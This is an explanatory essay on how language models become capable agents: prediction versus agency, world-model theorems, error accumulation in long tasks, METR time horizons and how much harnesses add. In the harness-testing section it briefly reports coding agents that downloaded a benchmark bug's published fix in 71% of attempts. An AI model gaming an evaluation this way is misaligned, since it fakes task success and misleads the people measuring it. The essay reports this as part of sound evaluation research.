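The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in 2023 that intelligence and agency can be largely separate, and compared language models to forklifts. Someone driving a forklift can lift more than any weightlifter, though the forklift has no aims of its own. Similarly, a model trained to predict text can supply intelligence to a person, or to a small program that turns the model into an agent.

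In his reply to Gwern's essay, Barak agrees that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. He disagrees about where the intelligence comes from. He thinks it grows with the computation and data used in training, and that prediction can use far more of both than acting can. An agent that learns the result of one repair an hour sees fewer than 9,000 results a year, while a model trained on stored text can check its predictions against the real next token trillions of times without waiting for anything to happen. Barak says that text prediction took 99.9% of the computation used to build GPT-3.5, and that the rest went into making it a useful chatbot.

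That figure is probably out of date, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is scored on the results. The share of computation a component uses also doesn't measure how much it contributes to ability. The rule that made Gemma 2 try every button first took almost no computation, which fits Barak's picture of a thin layer on top of a predictor, but without the rule the model explored badly.

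The training text also comes from people who did act. A model can learn from their experiments, as Lampinen and colleagues found, but people had to run those experiments first. The case for acquiring intelligence by prediction is therefore strongest in areas people have already explored thoroughly, and weaker where they have not, as with a new kind of machine.

A predictor may also pick up agency from its data. Gwern notes that GPT-3 became good at imitating agents purely by learning to predict text. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design meant to avoid this. It would explain the world from observations rather than act in it to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories to explain the data and another would use them to answer questions, both with explicit estimates of uncertainty. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

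For the bottling machine, such a system would report the probability of each fault. It could also calculate that the extra reading was worth £240, since this takes only prediction and arithmetic, and recommend taking the reading. So a system that never acts could choose observations well, provided that someone else made them. Its safety would depend partly on that person. Gwern warns that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them.

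### What a capable agent must know

If prediction supplies most of the intelligence, we should expect capable agents to contain good predictors. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody designed it to have one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that agents don't need one, because the world is its own best model and an agent can react to it directly.

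In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states and the agent always sees the current one. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and every state can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a robot's goal might be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer. The depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of $\delta$ if its chance of reaching any goal up to that depth is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

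$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate gets better as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing "restart" on a stopped machine works 70% of the time, and we want to find out whether the agent's behaviour reflects this. We give the agent a goal that it reaches if it presses a green button, then presses "restart" on the stopped machine 100 times with at most $k$ successes, or if it presses a red button first and gets more than $k$ successes in the same 100 tries. The first press commits it to one of the bets.

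When $k$ is small, a perfect agent presses red, because more than $k$ successes are likely. As we raise $k$, it switches to green at $k=70$, the median number of successes. Dividing by 100 gives the probability, 70%. An agent with a failure rate of one half may choose the worse bet only if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. Its first switch must therefore come between 68 and 72. The general formula is looser and allows an error of 6.5 percentage points, which shrinks to 0.65 points with 10,000 restarts.

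The same method fails for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices can't be used to bound the individual transition probabilities. An agent that always presses the button more likely to start the machine reveals which button is better, but it would behave the same way whether the chances were 2% and 1% or 99% and 98%.

Looking one step ahead is different from being a single-step model. The agent in the theorem is a fixed function from histories and goals to actions, so a model with fixed weights run in a loop could qualify. The method uses only the agent's first action for each goal, which the agent takes before receiving any feedback, so the knowledge must already be in the function. But the theorem applies only if the agent is competent enough, and that depends on what happens over the whole task.

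Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The agents had learned from recordings of random actions, so a system can become a capable planner without choosing its own training data, at least in a small world.

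The world model doesn't have to be complete. With 100 attempts and a failure rate of one half, the formula allows an error of about 4.5 in 1,000 in the estimated chance of an event whose real chance is 1 in 1,000, so the agent may know nothing useful about rare breakdowns. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent generally can't be competent at every goal in a world much larger than itself, and that competence at a few goals guarantees knowledge of only some transitions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose their actions partly at random. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that the model exists, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

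The theorem shows that the agents it covers must have world models, but not that a system with a world model must be an agent. A flight simulator, for example, models in detail how a plane responds to its controls but has no destination of its own. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats this separation of model from goal as the main advantage of world models, because one model of how the environment works can serve many tasks. Richens and colleagues describe passive oracles, including Bengio's proposal, as essentially world models that avoid agency. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that Scientist AI is impossible or is actually an agent.

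Turning a good world model into an agent may take little extra information. Once someone adds a goal and a planning procedure, the system has the information it needs to work out good actions, but doing so can still take enormous amounts of computation. The rules of Go fit on a page and are a perfect world model of the game, yet AlphaGo Zero, which had them from the start, played millions of games to learn to play well.

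## Can many short steps add up to a long task?

A planning procedure can call a model thousands of times, and each call is another chance to make a mistake. If one bad step ruins the result, a model that gets nearly every step right may still be useless for long tasks.

### How errors accumulate

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, made this argument in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". "Autoregressive" refers to the token-by-token generation described earlier. If each step is right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, then $n$ steps are all right with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy,

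$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so the model gets through 100 steps without error about 37% of the time. It gets through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

The same arithmetic also gives some reason for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to calculate the number of steps $H$ that a model can complete with probability $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

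A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Voting can provide that improvement without a better model. If three independent attempts at each step are each right 99% of the time, at least two of them are right with probability

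$$0.99^3 + 3 \times 0.99^2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.9997$$

and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%.

Real tasks depart from these assumptions, sometimes in ways that help the model. LeCun's formula assumes that errors can't be corrected, but a programming agent can run its code, see it crash and try again. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9%, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Many tasks also tolerate small errors, such as a spelling mistake in a repair note.

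Voting is less reliable than the calculation suggests if the attempts tend to fail together. Suppose one step in 1,000 is so misleading that every copy of the model gets it wrong. More votes won't help with those steps, so the chance of completing 1,000 steps can't exceed 37%. Voting also lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. With two possible answers and 40% accuracy, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

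Voting also requires votes that can be compared and a step that can be repeated. Numbers are easy to compare, but a diagnosis is harder because three calls may word it differently. Repeating a step is harder if it changes the machine. Three calls can each recommend a test at the bottling plant, but once the technician has loosened the belt for one test, the machine is no longer in the state that the other two calls were about.

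### Dividing the work

Voting on every step only works if someone has already divided the task into steps. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard intellectual work can be divided among many workers who each see only a small part of it. If this is true, a single-step model could contribute to work of any length, as long as something gives it the right piece on each call.

The chain of swaps described earlier divides perfectly, because combining two swaps gives a single rearrangement that leaves nothing out.

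Finding a fault may not divide so well. Suppose the bottling plant's log is 2,000 pages long and each of 200 workers summarises ten pages. One reads that the night shift switched to taller bottles, and another reads that the motor's current rose slightly at two in the morning. Neither fact looks important on its own, so both workers may leave it out, and then nobody who reads the summaries can connect the two. A supervisor could ask everyone to report bottle sizes and motor currents, but only after suspecting that they matter. Several rounds of questions might eventually reveal the connection if somebody thinks of the right ones to ask.

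### A million steps of the Towers of Hanoi

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a system called MAKER to divide a task into the smallest possible steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves), but then their success rate fell to zero.

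MAKER chose each move using separate calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that OpenAI did not train for long reasoning. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the harness put both into the prompt for the next step. No call included any more of the history, so the model acted as a single-step model, giving one written answer per call.

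At every step the harness kept collecting answers until one of them led every other by $k$ votes. If a call is right with probability $p$, and all wrong calls agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At 99% accuracy, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The table gives the chance of finishing without an error, also assuming 99% accuracy and independent errors.

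| Steps | One attempt per step | Majority of three | First answer to lead by four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 99% |

A lead of four takes only slightly more than four calls per step on average, because the first four calls usually agree. In the real run, the error rate was lower, around one in 1,000, and a lead of three was enough. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

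Dividing the task into small steps matters because voting on longer stretches quickly takes too many calls. If each call had produced 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy per move, the harness would have needed about 23,000 calls, on average, to get one correct vote.

Errors were not fully independent. Meyerson and colleagues had seen in early tests that a confused model tends to write long or badly formatted answers, so the harness discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. Even with this filter, one step took 18 votes. Each position was written as three lists of disks from bottom to top, and at that step some calls mistook the bottom disk in a list for the top one.

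The researchers supplied a great deal in advance, including the strategy, which was in every prompt: if the last move was not of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move of another disk. They also decided what counted as a step, what information each call needed and how the answer had to be formatted. Because they knew the correct moves, they could measure the error rate on a sample before choosing the lead.

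A short program could follow the same strategy without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say they wanted to test execution separately from insight, the ability to come up with the strategy. Their result, like the proofs that a language model can run any program, depends on somebody supplying the program. But it refutes the idea that a system built from unreliable calls must fail on long tasks.

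In a smaller experiment, the model decided more of how to split up the task. Some calls to the model proposed ways to split a multiplication into two easier problems, and others voted on the proposals. The system repeated this on the smaller problems, then combined the answers. With enough votes, it got every multiplication of two five-digit numbers right and 95% of those with six digits. This is more like factored cognition, though good ways to split up multiplication are already very well known. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or whether finding the right split is too hard for some of them.

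### When a model reads its own mistakes

Unlike MAKER, most agents don't start afresh at every step. They read a growing record of what they have done, including their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues measured how this affects how well models carry out long tasks. They too used a task in which the models didn't have to make their own plan.

Each model had a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, even when they had to answer without written reasoning. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

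Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which breaks the assumption of a constant error rate. The cause could have been the growing length of the record or the growing number of mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues edited the record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then tested the model on turn 100. With an error-free record, the largest models were still almost perfect. Models of every size did worse as the share of errors increased. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

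Reasoning models did not have this problem. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The record also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked on each turn more independently.

For Gemma 3 12B without reasoning, deleting all but the most recent turns also helped. That works here because the model needs only the latest total from the past, just as each MAKER call needs only the current position and the last move. It could fail at the bottling plant, where a reading from the first hour might matter in the tenth.

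Voting helped Gemma only slightly, even when it used as many tokens as written reasoning would have. This may be because all the votes on a turn came from the same model reading the same flawed record, so they were likely to share errors. A MAKER call, in contrast, received a position that had already won a vote.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried managed more than six. With it, the 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 2,176 and 432, respectively. Constant-depth circuits can add a long column of numbers, so the low figures without written reasoning don't reflect a theoretical limit.

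Adding numbers is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three benchmarks that test agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. In one case, an agent shopping online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

### METR's time horizon

The number of steps is a poor measure of length for most work, since nobody can say how many steps it takes to debug a program. METR uses human working time instead. Its researchers pay skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long each task takes them, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. They then fit the same kind of curve as Ward and colleagues did to find the agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which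 it succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long the agent runs.

METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve one each. It would count debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals another problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. By this standard, even the million-step Towers of Hanoi is arguably not very long. A simple formula gives the position after any number of moves, so a thousand workers could each start at a different point.

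According to METR, the horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, or about every 131 days if the trend is measured from 2023. In early 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* how that model's successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimate of about 12 hours. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. For comparison, GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning was about three minutes, though on a different mix of tasks.

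METR warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. When an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, few tasks remain that could show where it would start to fail.

The lengths of those tasks are uncertain too. Of the 31 that should take a person eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the rest. A later METR analysis found that such estimates are typically within a factor of four of the true time. Many of the tasks that look longest are probably shorter than estimated, which would inflate the horizons of the best models.

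The same analysis shows how much the result depends on a few tasks and on the shape of the curve. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about seven. If all the tasks are kept but every one shorter than 15 minutes is counted as a success, it drops from 12 hours to nine. The better record lowers the estimate because the same curve has to fit both short and long tasks. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks.

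METR's data also allow a rough check of LeCun's picture. If agents failed because of bad luck at independent steps, an agent that repeatedly tried a task near the limit of its ability would succeed on about half of the attempts. METR looked at GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most of these tasks, the outcome depended on whether GPT-5 could do that particular task, and repeating the attempt or taking a vote among several attempts would have made no difference.

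METR's tasks are also forgiving. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work: a program can score all of them, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That seems too strong, because a model that can debug software for the equivalent of a working day has an ability that earlier models lacked. But we can't tell from the horizon how long an agent could work where one wrong move does lasting damage.

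### Research tasks at OpenAI

Work that employees actually hand to agents gives another measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for serving models to users.

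The table doesn't fit independent errors either. If the longer tasks take about twice as long as the shorter ones, the October success rate should have fallen from 46% to $0.46^2$, or 21%, but it was 35%. In March it should have fallen from 23% to about 5%, but it was 13%. Agents may be correcting some of their errors, or researchers may be handing over long tasks only when they suit an agent. OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate could explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

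The rest of the work still needs people. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an earlier OpenAI finding from September that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

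These success rates look low beside METR's estimates. Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February, yet OpenAI's agents in October completed fewer than half of tasks that take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures like these to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is not exact, since the two organisations define tasks, lengths and success differently. But METR's own warnings give reason to expect a gap in this direction. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

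### Checking instead of voting

A striking example of a long task comes from mathematics, where a computer can check the whole result. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the speeds in the equations become infinite, which settled one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If every agent worked throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

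A reliable checker is far more powerful than a vote. Suppose that an agent finds a correct proof of some lemma, a small result needed for a larger one, in only 1% of its attempts. A vote among 500 attempts would probably pick a wrong answer if the wrong ones tended to agree. With a checker, one good attempt is enough, and the chance of at least one in 500 is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

if the attempts are independent. Once the lemma has passed, later steps can rely on it completely, so errors don't accumulate at all. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore strong evidence that many agents together can complete a very long and difficult task, and weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can tell a good step from a bad one.

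### What checked tasks leave untested

Most work has no such checker. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. Goals change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. At the bottling plant, it is easy to check whether a machine has restarted, but not whether a five-year plan will make the whole line more dependable. A thousand copies of a model might agree on a bad plan.

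In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They still expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can use reinforcement learning wherever a computer can score the attempts, which has helped most in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning is much harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where the result may not be clear for years.

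METR has begun to test this kind of work. A November update to its measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that are more open-ended and much longer than before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

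The newest models have similar trouble with ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

At OpenAI, people still supply most of the insight that Meyerson and colleagues left out of their test. Infobae reports that the researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, credited people with all of its central ideas and said models had helped carry them out. Two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with the company's coding agent. One said their main idea began to work well only after the agent suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would remain better than models at generating ideas for much longer.

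## How can one tell whether a loop adds ability or hides a lack of it?

An agent that finds faults at the bottling plant may succeed because its model is good at diagnosis, or because an engineer who knows the plant wrote "if the night shift changed the bottle size, check the guide rails first" into every prompt. Its score on the plant's machines could be the same either way, but the engineer's instruction would be little help at a sawmill.

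### What a loop can supply

A loop can supply more computation, since every call adds forward passes. It can bring in new information from outside, such as a temperature reading or a program's error message. It can keep a memory of earlier calls, and it can carry knowledge that the designer wrote into the harness, such as the line about guide rails.

Computation, outside information and memory help with almost any task, and a designer can provide them without knowing what the task will be. Knowledge in the harness is different because a person has already done part of the thinking. In the million-step Towers of Hanoi experiment, the researchers put the whole strategy into every prompt. Anyone who credits the model with it will overestimate how well the model would do on a puzzle that nobody had worked out for it.

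The boundary isn't always sharp, because a design choice can determine what information reaches the model. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), Kim, Seo and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B search a collection of articles twice before answering each question. One question depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. In the original harness, the second search restated the question, and the article about the producer, George Litto, never turned up in 128 attempts. A revised harness used the second search to look up the name found in the first. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122. The strategy of looking up a newly found name is knowledge built into the harness, but it would help with many other questions.

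### Rereading an answer and testing it

Suppose a model has written a repair plan. The harness can prompt the model to reread the plan for mistakes, or prompt the technician to try the plan and report what happens. Rereading gives the model more computation but no new facts about the machine. Trying the plan can rule out a plausible diagnosis.

In 2023, language models usually made their answers worse when they reviewed them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, probably because being asked to look for problems pushed it towards another plausible option.

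Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues traced these to flaws in the comparisons. Some studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 89.7% on the same multiple-choice questions. But each question has five options, so a program that replaced every wrong answer with a random untried option would correct half the errors in two rounds and reach 87.9%.

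A study of debates between copies of a model compared them with a vote over only three responses, fewer than the debates used. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems for two rounds, they wrote nine responses per problem and got 83.0% right. A vote over nine independent responses got 88.2%. On another task, writing text under constraints, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the request for a revision contained better instructions than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the better instructions in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and revising the answer lowered the score to 75.1%.

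Newer models are better at correcting themselves. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them without outside feedback. The largest gains came on a logic problem in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a whole formula holds. On average, a second look removed about two thirds of the errors. Such a problem can be very hard to solve, but checking a solution only requires going through the formula clause by clause. The models changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases on this task, but in up to 13% on harder general reasoning. Gemini Pro, the strongest of the five, gained little on most tasks, perhaps because it already corrects itself while it reasons. The study did not compare a second look with a vote that used as many calls, so a second look may not be the best use of the extra computation.

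Small models still have trouble correcting themselves, and *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that the longer they spend on it, the less accurate they tend to be. A large part of the difficulty seems to be finding the mistake. According to *AhaPro* (2026), earlier research found that models correct their reasoning better when someone tells them where the error is. This is one reason an error message with a line number is so useful to a programming agent.

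### The refinement loops of ARC Prize 2025

An ARC puzzle typically gives three examples of an input grid with its output grid. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the refinement loop as the main theme of the 2025 competition. In one common version, a model proposes several rules, written as programs or in plain language. The harness applies each rule to the example inputs and gives the model any differences from the known outputs. The model then proposes better rules, and the loop repeats until one rule reproduces every example.

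A harness by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31, so part of the gain may come from more attempts.

When the rule is a program, a computer can run it, so the feedback comes from outside the model. But the example grids were already in the prompt, so the loop provides no new information about the puzzle. It replaces the model's unreliable assessment of its own rule with a reliable check, which makes it more like a proof checker than a technician loosening a belt. The check also depends on having examples, and a wrong rule can fit all three examples in the prompt.

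### Four tests

Four tests help to separate what the designer put into a harness from what the model does with extra computation, information and memory:

1. Does the gain carry over to tasks the designer never saw?
2. Does it survive when someone removes the task-specific hints?
3. Does the harness beat a plain loop that uses the same amount of computation?
4. Can the model build the procedure itself, or absorb it in training?

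A harness that fails all four tests may still be worth using. The line about guide rails saves time at the plant, but it isn't evidence of the model's ability.

On the first test, gains tend to shrink but not disappear. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes an automatic method that revised a harness while GPT-5.4 worked on a set of tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the finished harness, its success rate rose by 8 points on those tasks and by 3.4 points on others. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a similar experiment with three tasks that involved making computer systems faster. The average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same kind, but showed no clear gain on unrelated tasks. So these harnesses contained some good general practice along with knowledge that helped only on a narrow group of tasks.

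The second test is easier to run on a harness than on a model's weights, because people can read the harness's code. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which describes a method for having a coding agent write harnesses, notes that hard-coded answers are visible on inspection. But hints can also come through the tools. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han first gave coding agents web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the published fix for the bug in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

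### Equal computation and more reliable answers

Harnesses that coordinate several agents often fail the third test. *PACE* (2026) pools 360 comparisons between such systems and a single model allowed several samples. The multi-agent systems scored about 5 points lower on average and did better in only 24% of the comparisons. Half of the comparisons come from one study, but the gap remains when that study is excluded. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a reason to expect this at equal budgets, which is that agents lose information when they pass messages to each other, as the workers did when each summarised ten pages of the plant's log. *PACE* also cites an exception, financial research tasks with parts that agents can do in parallel.

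A harness can also raise the success rate without letting the model solve anything new. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a system solves task $i$ in one attempt. Over $N$ tasks, the expected share that it solves at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose one system always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, while a second system solves each task half of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per task, the first still solves 50%, and the second solves 99.9%.

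Kim and colleagues used this measure to compare harnesses before and after automatic improvement. On 100 legal cases where the model has to name the criminal charges, a better harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 by 25 points. But with 64 attempts per case, the model solved 56 cases, up from 53, having gained seven and lost four. Nearly all of the improvement came from succeeding more often on cases the model could already solve sometimes. With the original harness, a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did worse on a single attempt but solved 60 cases with 64 attempts at each.

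The results differed when the harness affected what the model could observe. In AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, the share of hard tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 83% to between 89% and 92%. The *Blow Out* question is another clear example, since no number of attempts would have helped with the old harness. This fits the difference between rereading and testing. A harness that only rearranges a fixed input mostly makes the model more reliable, while one that improves what the model sees can make new tasks solvable.

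More reliable answers are still valuable, especially in long tasks, where errors accumulate.

### Harnesses for coding and research

If performance came mostly from the designer's knowledge, a model should do much better in an elaborate harness than in a simple one. Several recent studies kept the model fixed and changed the harness.

In February 2026, METR compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. One of METR's harnesses, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, mostly on repairing software. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*,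 gave five models general assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025 by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a site that compares agents, reports how well agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data.

| Study | Harnesses | Difference for the same model |
|---|---|---|
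| METR | Claude Code or Codex against METR's own | No significant difference in time horizon |
| Vats and Golev | Goose, OpenCode, OpenHands-SDK | 0–8 points |
| Liu and Han | Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode | Usually under 5 points, 14 at most |
| Starace | ReAct and two with separate planning | Up to 28 points |
| *CORE-Bench is solved* | Claude Code against CORE-Agent | 36 points for Claude Opus 4.5 |

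A large difference may mean that one harness is bad, not that the other is especially good. Opus 4.5 reproduced 42% of the results in CORE-Agent, the leaderboard's own harness, and 78% in Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 had reached 51% in CORE-Agent, so that harness was probably holding the newer model back. The team suggests that its detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may get in the way of stronger ones. In this case the harness was hiding an ability. (The final score of 95% came from correcting errors in the grading, which has nothing to do with the harness.)

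The fit between model and harness also matters. The leaderboard team's other explanation is that the Claude 4.5 models are better tuned to Claude Code. Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, yet led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The Qwen result seems to arise because OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, and all but one of them failed.

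Starace turned off the models' reasoning to save money, which may partly explain the 28-point difference for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. With reasoning off, a harness that makes a model plan before it acts supplies something the model might otherwise have done itself. The simple loop also had different web tools, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Smaller differences could be due to chance. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged agent differed by up to 6 points. With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, and even the 8-point gap that Vats and Golev found has a confidence interval that reaches zero.

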